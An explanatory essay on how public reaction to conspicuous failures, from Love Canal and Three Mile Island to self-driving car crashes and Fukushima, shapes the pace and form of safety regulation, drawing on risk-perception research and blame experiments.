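# How public reaction to conspicuous AI failures shapes safety regulation

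## How people judge risk, and how failures reach lawmakers

Governments often write or tighten safety rules after a conspicuous accident, and they have begun to do the same with artificial intelligence. People have demanded new rules after crashes of driverless taxis, suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and break-ins by AI agents. The attention a failure attracts, called its salience, depends only loosely on how often such failures happen or how much harm they do. Regulators therefore have to decide when a single failure justifies changing the rules.

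The risk that a failure indicates depends partly on how much the system has been used. The base rate of a failure is how often it happens per unit of use. Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, such as the number of miles, users or conversations. Suppose that human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles, and that a new robotaxi fleet kills one person in its first 10 million. The fleet's observed rate is ten times the human one, but one death is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 56 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet could be four times safer than human drivers or more than fifty times as dangerous. If the one death had come after a billion miles, over which human drivers would have killed about ten people, it would have been evidence that the fleet was safer.

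A failure's cause can also matter, and counting failures doesn't capture it. If investigators find that a car crashed because its sensors fail in heavy rain, they have learned something about every car in the fleet from one crash. So a single failure can justify a new rule when exposure is small and the event changes a sensible estimate of the failure rate, or when its cause is a flaw that will recur, but public reaction doesn't follow either test very closely.

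### How people judge a risk

Few people who see a news story about a failure know how much the technology is used, so they estimate the risk from memory. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) introduced the term "availability heuristic" for judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of its studies, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Of these people, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that the letters appear there twice as often. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K, for example, are easier to think of than words that have it third.

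The heuristic usually works because frequent events are easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Read the Sequences' *Availability* recounts a 1978 study in which people thought that accidents kill about as many people as disease does, when disease kills about sixteen times as many. Tversky and Kahneman had no experiment on the effect of witnessing an accident, so they appealed to the reader's experience of feeling less safe after passing an overturned car. Insurance gives firmer evidence. Sunstein (2002) notes in *Probability Neglect* that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then declines steadily as memories fade.

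Availability also narrows what people prepare for. In a 1962 study of flood plains, which Tversky and Kahneman quote, the geographer Robert Kates found that managers seemed to worry only about losses up to the size of those from recent floods. A regulator who reasons the same way will write a rule to prevent a repeat of the last accident.

Some accidents with few victims frighten people more than others with many, and ease of recall does not explain why. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had people rate hazards on a long list of qualities, and found that two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. The first, "dread", covers lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The second, "unknown", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their harm. Slovic's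 1987 review of this work, *Perception of Risk*, reports that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated.

These studies led to the idea of signal value, which is what people think an accident reveals about future danger, beyond the harm it did. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, contrasts a train wreck with a mishap at a nuclear reactor. The wreck may kill many people but cause little stir beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A reactor mishap that hurts nobody may still cause wide alarm if people take it as a sign that the operators do not understand or control the reactor. That interpretation can be sensible, because people may learn more from a failure in an unfamiliar system than from one in a familiar system, for the same reason as with the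 sensor fault in the example above. The problem is that people react before investigators have established the cause.

Sunstein adds a different mechanism, "probability neglect", in which people focus on a bad outcome that stirs strong emotion and largely stop considering how likely it is. Availability distorts people's estimate of the probability, whereas neglect makes the probability matter less to them. The clearest demonstration comes from Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid taking part in an imagined experiment that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock.

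| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker support. Eighty-three law students stated what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment by 173 percent when the cancer was described plainly and by 81 percent when it was described gruesomely, but the difference was not statistically significant. People are also insensitive to small probabilities when nothing frightening is at stake. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that average willingness to pay for insurance did not vary among risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, though each person saw only one of the figures and so could not compare them. There is therefore more evidence that people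 are generally insensitive to small probabilities than that fear adds to the effect. Peter Sandman and colleagues did find an added effect of fear when they compared reactions to nuclear waste and to radon, a natural radioactive gas. People reported a much greater threat from the waste even when the stated risk was identical.

For lawmakers, Sunstein expects the result to be pressure to act on any vivid and frightening harm, however unlikely it is to recur. Statistics may correct someone who overestimates a probability, and will do much less for someone who is not thinking about probability at all. Yet regulators cannot simply dismiss small numbers. Sunstein points out that a risk of 1 in 500,000, which one person may reasonably ignore, deserves attention when 200 million people face it; that comes to 400 expected victims. (Blame matters as well as fear, as experiments on self-driving crashes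 have found, and Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, dispute how far Sunstein is right to treat public fear as error.)

### Pace and form

Pace is one of two outcomes that describe what a government does after a failure. It is the time from the event to the first binding action, such as an emergency order, a suspended permit, a regulation or a statute. A company's voluntary promise does not count. An agency that already has the power to suspend a permit can act within days, while a legislature with no existing law to build on may need years.

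Form is the kind of rule that results. A government can ban an activity, require incident reports, or require a permit that the operator must earn and can lose. It can rely on liability, which makes someone pay for harm after the fact. It can also demand a safety case or issue a design mandate, which prescribes a particular feature or component.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its top claim might be that a robotaxi driving in one city at up to 40 miles per hour injures people no more often than human drivers do there. Narrower claims support it, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night and that it stops safely when a sensor fails. The argument explains why the narrower claims are together enough to establish the top one, and states its assumptions, such as that the fleet stays off the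 road in snow. Test results, simulations, crash records and engineering analyses provide the evidence for each claim. The operator writes the case and the regulator probes it, so the operator has to show that the system is safe. Under a design mandate, the regulator instead has to know in advance which feature matters. After a failure, investigators can search the case for the claim or assumption that proved false.

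### From the event to the law

Most people hear of an accident from others, and each retelling can change the story. Kasperson and colleagues used an idea from communications theory to describe this, in which a signal grows stronger or weaker at every relay. The relays, which they called "amplification stations", include scientists, public agencies, the news media, activist groups and circles of friends. They expected heavy coverage, open disagreement among experts, dramatic presentation and the story's symbolism to strengthen a signal. Signals can also fade. The public took little interest in the dangers of smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, though these were serious and well documented.

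The response then has effects of its own, which spread outward. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than a quarter, whoever had made it. New regulation is another such secondary effect in this framework, along with lost sales and higher insurance costs. Social amplification implies that regulation will come quickly for hazards that get heavy, contested and dramatic coverage, and slowly or not at all for those that get muted coverage. It gives little indication of what form the rules will take, except that they are likely to reach firms that had no part in the accident. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a full theory would ever predict particular public responses.

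In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, first published in 1999, Kuran and Sunstein (2007) describe how alarm about a hazard can reinforce itself. Some people know little about the hazard and adopt the belief that others seem to hold. Others have doubts but keep quiet or join in because dissent would make them look callous. As more people express alarm, the danger comes to mind more easily, which persuades still more people, and skeptics become harder to find. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and they call the activists, officials or companies who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs". They grant that such campaigns sometimes do good by forcing attention to problems a society has long neglected.

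Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a disused waterway near Niagara Falls, New York, where the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953. Houses and a school were later built beside it. The canal overflowed in 1976, and in June 1978 a resident named Lois Gibbs read frightening stories about it in the local paper. She organized a petition, went door to door and kept the story in the national news. That August the state declared a health emergency and President Carter declared a federal one. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund statute, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion for these cleanups. By Kuran and Sunstein's account, follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

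On this evidence, a cascade moves slowly and then very fast. Two years passed between the overflow and the crisis, but only about two months between Gibbs's first alarm and the emergency declarations. A rule produced this way would probably take a form that suits the hazard that drew public attention, and it would probably last because questioning it remains risky. The mechanism is somewhat uncertain, because private doubts leave few records and it is hard to tell a cascade from many people independently drawing the same conclusion from the same alarming reports.

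Love Canal also fits an explanation that relies much less on psychology. The Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting an ambitious law on contaminated sites before the story broke in 1978. The political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transportation policy, described lawmaking as three largely independent streams: problems, proposals and politics. As *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) summarizes the idea, a policy window opens briefly when someone can join a recognized problem to a ready proposal while the political mood is favorable. Kingdon thought a problem could come to notice through a focusing event or through a change in an indicator such as the crime rate, which is close to what a base rate measures. He also thought that it often takes a focusing event to get anyone in government to look at an indicator.

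Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland limits the term to disasters, meaning sudden, rare and harmful events that strike a particular community and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. Love Canal fits this definition poorly because it came to public notice gradually, over two years. Harms that build up case by case may also fit it poorly, and may depend more on a campaigner like Gibbs to turn them into an event.

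Birkland makes modest claims about how quickly events change policy. He looks for an event's effects over the following two years, concedes that nobody can tell how "focal" an event was until afterward, and stresses that it may change nothing. Advocates push for quick action while alarm is high, and their opponents try to slow the process until the drawbacks of acting become apparent.

The prediction about the form a rule will take is more specific. Advocates present the event as proof that existing policy failed and argue for the remedy they already favored, so the rule that passes should resemble a proposal that predates the failure. A rule produced by fear alone should instead target whatever was most vivid about the accident. Each account explains part of what happened at Love Canal, because the agency was working on its draft before the headlines, but Congress passed a law only after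 them.

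## Experiments on how people judge self-driving crashes

Whom people blame for an accident may affect what kind of rule they ask for. People who blame a careless driver are likely to want the driver punished, while those who blame the car have more reason to want rules for the company that built it. Psychologists can use self-driving cars to study this directly, by describing the same crash to two groups of people and changing only whether a person or the car was driving.

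Most of the experiments use vignettes, short accounts of an imagined crash. Their results seem to conflict, since people blamed the human more in some and the machine more in others. Much of the conflict comes from mixing crashes in which a human shared the driving with crashes in which the machine drove alone.

### Crashes with a human at the wheel

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, studied cars with two drivers. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver watches and steps in if the primary driver makes a mistake. In Tesla's Autopilot, the machine is the primary driver and the human is the secondary driver. Toyota's Guardian system reverses these roles. In each vignette the car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused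 the death.

The experiments compared two kinds of crash in which a car with a primary driver and a backup driver hits a pedestrian. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the backup swerves into the pedestrian, so only the backup has made a mistake. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup fails to swerve away, so both have made a mistake.

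When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver far more than the other, by 64 points in the first study and 58 in the second. Whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. When both erred, people blamed the human more than the machine, but that gap varied a lot across the five studies.

| Participants | What they read | Extra blame on the human (points) |
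|---|---|---|
| 786 US online workers | Short description | 16.9 |
| 382 US online workers | Short description | 17.5 |
| 389 online workers | Dilemma between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 375 people | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 2,000 people, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may under-react to faulty automation when a human was supposed to be supervising it. The second study supports this conclusion. A fully automated car that failed to avoid the pedestrian received 75.6 points of blame and responsibility. The machine received 59.5 points when it was driving with a human as backup, and 48.5 when it was the backup to a human. Some of the blame that would otherwise go to the machine and its maker therefore seems to go to the person in the car.

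How much this matters among the general public is less certain. The last two groups in the table read the same kind of article, but the gap fell from 10.7 points to 2.6 in the representative sample. Those 2,000 people still gave the machine about 66 points of blame. The participants also read about the crashes alone and knew they were imaginary. After a real crash, people see pictures of the victim, read opinion columns and hear what community leaders think, and any of these could shift the blame in either direction.

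In a 2021 *Risk Analysis* study, Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues got a different result with cars that drive themselves under human supervision. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants judged a crash caused by either the automation or the human. They blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than a human driver, and thought the victim should receive more compensation when the automation caused the crash. They also rated the automation's crash as more severe and less acceptable, whether the victim died or was injured.

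Only one party was at fault in these crashes, so participants could not shift blame from a faulty machine to an inattentive supervisor. That explains why the results differ from those for the two-error crashes in the earlier experiments, but not why participants judged the machine more harshly than in the earlier one-error crashes, where people had treated humans and machines about equally. The wording of the crash descriptions may be the reason. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that in Liu's descriptions a "malfunction" caused the machine's crash and "inattentiveness" caused the human's. A malfunction is more likely than one driver's lapse to recur in other cars, so participants may have had good reason to judge the two crashes differently.

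### Crashes with no human driver

Zhang and colleagues, most of them psychologists at Cardiff University, matched their scenarios more closely. They showed 206 UK residents six traffic incidents, each with three outcomes: a near miss, a collision without injury and a collision with injury. Half the participants read that the driver was an "advanced autonomous computer system", and half that it was an experienced human. The researchers gave both drivers an impeccable safety record. In one scenario, a child runs out from between two parked cars, and the vehicle swerves and either avoids everything or hits one of the cars. Each scenario left some doubt about how much the vehicle was responsible and how much somebody else was.

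Participants blamed the automated system more than the human in five of the six scenarios. The difference was statistically reliable but modest, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in the ratings. Participants blamed the human driver more in the sixth, where pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus as the vehicle was passing it.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how much warning the driver had. An alert human who sees a bus at a stop can guess that passengers will get off and cross the road. In the other scenarios the danger appeared suddenly, and people may expect a computer to react faster than a person. The researchers tested this by giving 200 new participants four scenarios in two versions. In the version with a clear warning, for example, a pedestrian at the curb faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, while in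 the other version the pedestrian steps backward into the road. As predicted, participants blamed the machine more when there was little warning and the human more when the warning was clear. The effect was weak, though, explaining only about 2 percent of the variation (p = 0.032), so foreseeability is a plausible explanation that needs a stronger test.

The outcome also affected blame. In the first experiment, people blamed the automated system more than the human after a collision, but blamed them about equally after a near miss. In the second, they tended to blame the human more after a near miss. This is a problem for safety regulation because a near miss can expose the same fault as a collision. A public that reacts only to collisions will press for a remedy later than an engineer with the same information would.

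*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) also found that people judge machines more harshly than humans when there is no second driver. In the first study, 198 people read six stories about a driver's mistake that caused a crash. In the second, 317 people read five. The situations were simple or complex, and the second study added novel ones, such as having to break a traffic rule to get past a stationary vehicle. People blamed both human and machine drivers less when the situation was harder. In the second study, average blame was about 73 points out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. People blamed machines more than humans overall in both studies, although the second gave no clear result for simple situations.

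These results do not fit the Cardiff explanation very well. If people blame a driver for falling short of their expectations, they should be more lenient toward machines in novel situations, where humans have the advantage, but Franklin and colleagues did not find this. Their participants also thought the machine was more likely than the human to make a mistake, so high expectations of machines cannot easily explain the extra blame. One weakness is that participants were asked about this after reading five stories in which the driver crashed. Zhang and colleagues reply that "difficulty" combines several things, such as unfamiliarity and poor visibility, that may affect blame in different ways. Both groups agree that people tend to blame a machine more when it is driving alone, but they disagree about why.

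The differences are small on a 100-point scale, but Franklin and colleagues argue that social influence and news coverage could magnify them, much as in an availability cascade. None of these experiments tested that idea, because every participant answered alone.

### Who should pay

Blame can shape safety rules through the courts. Where no agency has set a standard, judges and juries in effect set one by deciding when a manufacturer must pay. Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient toward the makers of shared-control cars, so they conclude that federal safety rules may be needed. As a precedent, they cite car makers before the 1960s, who faced little liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people attributed crashes to drivers' mistakes. Manufacturers designed cars to protect people in a crash only after legislation forced them to.

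In a legal analysis, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) predict nearly the reverse, that jurors will be particularly harsh on automated vehicles that use unfamiliar artificial intelligence and hurt people despite claims of better safety. They expect punitive damages to be more frequent and larger than in past lawsuits over defective vehicles. The two predictions are compatible if juries are lenient when a human was supervising and harsh when nobody was.

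The best evidence that people judge self-driving vehicles more harshly comes from trial judges. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 967 of them accounts of the same accident, involving either a self-driving or a human-driven vehicle. The judges assigned more liability to the self-driving vehicle and treated identical injuries as more serious when it caused them. Judges know negligence law and are used to setting their own reactions aside, so this harshness cannot be only a habit of untrained people who answer online surveys. However, the judges were deciding hypothetical cases, without lawyers to argue each side or expert witnesses to explain the crash.

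In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants rated how much five parties were to blame after a vehicle hit a pedestrian. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. They also blamed the government more when the crash was severe. Officials who expect this have a reason to act quickly after a serious crash, regardless of what it shows about the technology.

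People also assign some blame to users. In *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, a study of responsibility for crashes of fully automated cars, participants from China and South Korea held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis. The participants thought that someone who chooses a driverless car should foresee that it might cause harm, but did not think that the occupants had more control over the driving.

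### How safe people say the cars must be

A regulator who wants to avoid a backlash might try to find out in advance how safe the public wants self-driving cars to be. The best-known answer comes in two versions, which differ because they compare self-driving cars with different things. One is that the cars must be four to five times as safe as human drivers. The other, as Franklin and colleagues put it, is that they must be "multiple orders of magnitude safer". Both come from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), a survey of 499 people in China.

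Each participant in the survey considered either self-driving or human-driven cars and rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers calculated the share of people who accepted each death rate and fitted a curve to the results, which let them estimate the rate that, for example, half of the participants would accept from each kind of car. The acceptable rate for self-driving cars was about a quarter to a fifth of the rate for human-driven ones. The phrase "four to five times as safe" comes from that ratio, since no participant was recorded as naming a multiple. The much larger figure comes from comparing the acceptable rate for self-driving cars with the actual rate of road deaths.

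In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and compared the results with those from China.

| Deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half would accept this from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Half would accept this from human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |

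In both countries the second row is a little over four times the first. The third row is about 38 times the first in South Korea and 376 times in China. Press coverage confused these two ratios. Insurance Journal (2018) said "four to five times as safe" meant cutting current traffic deaths by 75 to 80 percent. In South Korea that would still leave 17 to 21 deaths per million, roughly eight to ten times what half the respondents said they would accept.

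The table also shows why such answers are a poor guide to behavior. Half of the Koreans said they would accept no more than 10 deaths per million from ordinary cars, but the real number is more than eight times as high, and people keep driving. As Liu, Wang and Vincent note, people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of cars. They may also have trouble telling very small probabilities apart. Both problems affect the answers about self-driving and human-driven cars alike, so the ratio between the two is more informative than the absolute numbers.

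A more direct test gave some support to the ratio. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 273 South Korean students to imagine a ride in a human-driven taxi or in a self-driving taxi with the same safety record as the average human driver. On a 10-point scale, willingness to ride averaged 6.1 for the human-driven taxi and 4.6 for the self-driving one. Among another 120 Koreans, who considered a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe, willingness averaged 5.6, which was not significantly different from the human-driven taxi's score. Participants found the risks of these two taxis equally acceptable, but the safer self-driving taxi still frightened them more. The researchers tested only equal and fivefold safety, so twofold safety might also have been enough.

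When the two taxis were equally safe, people still found the risk of the self-driving one less acceptable. Self-driving cars evoked more fear and dread in this study and a similar one with 292 Chinese students, but lower trust in the car's driving was the main statistical explanation for the lower acceptance. Fear mattered more for whether people were willing to get in. If that pattern holds more widely, a regulator may gain more by giving people grounds to trust the safety checks than by trying to calm them.

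In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) offer another reason people demand that self-driving cars be very safe, based on three studies with 4,566 participants in total. Besides distrusting algorithms, many people believe that they drive better than average, so a car slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. The average is also a questionable standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. The safety researcher Phil Koopman prefers to compare the cars with a "careful and competent" human driver, as Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains.

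Whether regulators should set the threshold where the public wants it is a harder question. A 2017 analysis by the policy researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Kalra and Groves estimated that the earlier start could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 15 years, partly because the cars would improve with experience on the road. Liu, Wang and Vincent object that cars only slightly safer than humans would still kill many people, and that an early start could increase deaths if the public over-reacted and refused to use the cars. They do not recommend writing their own ratio into law either, because a strict threshold could keep the cars from getting the driving experience they need to reach it.

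By 2026 at least one company reported passing the lower threshold. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) cites research by Waymo, the robotaxi company, covering more than 220 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, or about one-seventeenth of the human rate. But the survey questions were about deaths, and 220 million miles is too few to estimate a death rate very precisely.

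### Whether statistics change the judgment

If people overreact because they know about the crash but not the base rate, telling them the base rate should reduce the overreaction. Wong (2019), in *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?*, tested this with 600 drivers from the UK and Hong Kong. Each read an invented news report about an autonomous vehicle killing a pedestrian. One version then described the victim and the accident, and briefly noted at the end that such vehicles had greatly reduced crashes and deaths. The other gave figures for the reduction, described the car's advanced equipment and mentioned that this was only the second accident of its kind that year.

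Readers of the statistical version rated autonomous vehicles slightly safer, averaging 2.90 on a five-point scale against 2.72 for readers of the victim-focused version. The type of report explained about 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Both averages were below the midpoint, so even readers of the statistical version leaned toward thinking the vehicles unsafe. The experiment probably understates the effect of statistics, because the victim-focused version also mentioned the reduction. But the statistical version also praised the car's technology, which may have produced part of the difference. No group read only the bare facts of the crash, so it is impossible to tell how much the statistics reduced the crash's effect on ratings.

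Information may work better if people receive it before the failure. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), about 70 participants received information that made an automated car seem more or less risky, or no such information, before judging how it performed. The information accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in how much they then trusted the car. That is a very large effect, but participants rated their trust soon after reading the information and may partly have been repeating what they had read. When the car made errors, perceived risk rose more among people who had received no information than among those warned of high risk. This suggests that an honest warning could soften the reaction to a later failure, although the difference was not statistically significant in this small sample.

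Greater trust may not reduce blame, however. In the first Cardiff experiment, people who trusted self-driving cars more beforehand also trusted the car more after an incident, with correlations of about 0.6, but their earlier trust had almost no relation to how much they blamed it. Franklin and colleagues found a link between trust and blame, but trust explained less than 3 percent of the variation. Publicizing safety records might therefore keep people riding in the cars without much reducing the demand for someone to be held responsible for a crash.

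Direct experience seems to change attitudes more than figures do. In an earlier field experiment by Peng Liu and colleagues, 300 people rode in a semi-automated car, and the ride significantly increased their trust and reduced their negative feelings, according to the Society for Risk Analysis. Khan (2022), in *A Multiple-Case Study Exploring Risk Perceptions and Social Acceptability of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that dread and unfamiliarity declined among Japanese residents between 2017 and 2020, a period with two well-publicized demonstrations of the technology. The demonstrations may not have caused the decline, since much else happened in those years. Both studies measured attitudes after the technology had worked as intended, and people who enjoyed a ride may still react strongly when a similar car kills someone. Khan cites an analysis of 1.7 million tweets in which messages about autonomous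 vehicles became more negative after reports of a fatal crash.

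## Nuclear accidents and the measured cost of the response

The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 show the harm that a government's reaction to a real accident can cause, which experiments with imagined crashes cannot. Neither release of radiation killed many people, but both accidents led to large changes in policy. For Fukushima, economists have estimated how many people died because of those changes.

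### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a power plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce the rising pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, so the operators relied on the water level in a connected tank, which was misleadingly high. They cut back the emergency cooling water to keep that tank from overfilling, and the core overheated and partly melted.

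Very little radiation from Three Mile Island reached the public. The NRC puts the average extra dose among the roughly 2 million people in the area at 1 millirem, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Someone standing at the edge of the site throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem, no more than people there get from natural sources in a year. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh, among others, concluded that the release had negligible effects on health. *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an engineering history page on ETHW, reports that more than 100,000 residents nevertheless fled. Most were home by April 4.

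Some of the alarm was reasonable. The operators had misunderstood what their reactor was doing, partly because of instruments and training that other plants might share.

The NRC's new requirements covered most of what had gone wrong. Plants had to improve equipment such as relief valves and automatic shutdown systems, give operators better instruments and training, and notify the NRC immediately of significant events. They also had to rehearse their emergency plans, which they now do several times a year. The NRC expanded a program begun in 1977 so that at least two of its inspectors work full time at every plant. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The rulemaking took years, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* follows it to 1985.

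### The end of American reactor orders

Many people believe the accident stopped the building of nuclear plants in the United States. A common account, given by ETHW, is that stricter oversight made plants far more expensive to run and led many utilities to cancel planned plants. The dates seem to fit. Orders for new reactors ended in 1979, according to AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, and no new plant began construction for decades.

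But orders had been falling since the mid-1970s. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), which draws on work by the energy researchers Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey, notes that utilities had already canceled many planned plants before the accident and safety rules were already getting stricter. AIER traces the industry's problems to the 1960s, when Westinghouse and General Electric sold reactors with performance guarantees that set off a rush of orders. The two companies lost money on the guarantees and withdrew them, which left utilities and their customers to bear the risk. Subsidies encouraged many different designs and ever larger plants, which contributed to cost overruns and construction failures in the 1970s. AIER is hostile to regulation and also blames the regulators, but it explains most of the decline without reference to the accident.

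The accident may still have prevented a recovery. A utility undecided about a reactor in 1980 faced stricter rules and a more frightened public than it had two years earlier. Nobody can observe how many orders would have come without the accident, so the timing shows at most that it reinforced a decline already well under way.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

The most useful base rate for electricity is deaths per terawatt-hour. A terawatt-hour is about as much electricity as 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) compares the main energy sources by this rate.

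| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |

On these figures, coal kills about 800 times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, and gas about 90 times as many. Most coal and gas deaths come from air pollution. The nuclear figure includes deaths from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents.

The nuclear death rate depends on how many people Chernobyl killed, which researchers dispute. AI Impacts cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 excess cancer deaths. Reactors worldwide have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so adding all 9,000 deaths would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.12 deaths per terawatt-hour. Coal would still be about 200 times as deadly as nuclear power, and gas more than 20 times as deadly.

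The coal and gas figures are older because Our World in Data takes them from a 2007 study, and they vary with a plant's filters and the number of people living downwind. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman, Choirat and colleagues, 2023) used death records from Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, to attribute 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal plants. It found these particles about twice as deadly as fine particles in general, which suggests that some older estimates were too low. But coal's share of deaths from fine particles fell from 25 percent before 2009 to 7 percent after 2012, so the rate for a modern American plant may be well below the one in the table. Neither adjustment comes close to changing the order of the energy sources in the table.

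The public has ranked these risks very differently. In research Slovic reviewed in 1987, small groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power first. Risk experts ranked it 20th and electricity from other sources 9th. Nuclear power scores very high on both of Slovic's dimensions, dread and the unknown, while pollution from a coal plant is familiar and rarely makes news.

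### Japan after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the grid connection and backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors lost their cooling, hydrogen exploded, and radioactive material escaped. AI Impacts cites an estimate of 130 eventual cancer deaths, probably too few to detect. Japan then shut down all its nuclear reactors and later restarted some.

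Utilities replaced the lost nuclear power with fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compares regions over time to test whether the higher prices killed people. Prices rose by different amounts because some regions had relied on nuclear power more than others. The paper finds that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather.

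*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), an earlier version of the work, attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices, against 1,232 from the evacuation around the plant. It concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. The difference is much too small to support that conclusion. The stronger argument is that the 1,280 deaths were in 21 cities with only 28 percent of Japan's population. If the effect was the same everywhere, the national total would be about 4,600, also well above later official counts of roughly 2,300 deaths linked to the evacuation. But people elsewhere may heat their homes differently, so the national total is much less certain than the finding that high prices raised deaths in cold weather.

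Other research raises a question about what caused the deaths. Japan was short of electricity after the shutdown, so the government ran energy-saving campaigns with targets that differed by region. Its recommendations included setting air conditioners to 28°C on hot days. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2022) used the differences between targets to show that the campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days. It also found that appeals and other non-price incentives explained most of the drop in electricity use.

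Both findings can be true, since one mainly concerns the cold and the other mainly the heat. However, a region that lost a lot of nuclear power could face both higher prices and a stricter target, so the two effects are hard to separate. The distinction matters for policy because the remedies differ. Deaths from high prices result from replacing cheap electricity with expensive electricity, and a government could reduce them by helping people pay for heating. The campaigns caused deaths through the way the government handled the shortage, and it could have told elderly people to keep their air conditioning on.

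### Germany's phase-out

After Fukushima, Germany acted faster and more drastically than most countries, though it had no accident of its own. An estimated 250,000 people protested in the following days and weeks. The government almost immediately suspended its plans to keep reactors running longer and took eight older ones offline. By May it had decided to close all seventeen reactors by 2022, and the last three closed in 2023.

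Around 2000, a coalition government that included the Green Party had already negotiated a phase-out with the same end date. Angela Merkel's government then postponed the last closures into the 2030s, shortly before the Fukushima accident. The accident revealed no new fault in German reactors, but it revived an existing proposal, as Birkland's account of focusing events would predict.

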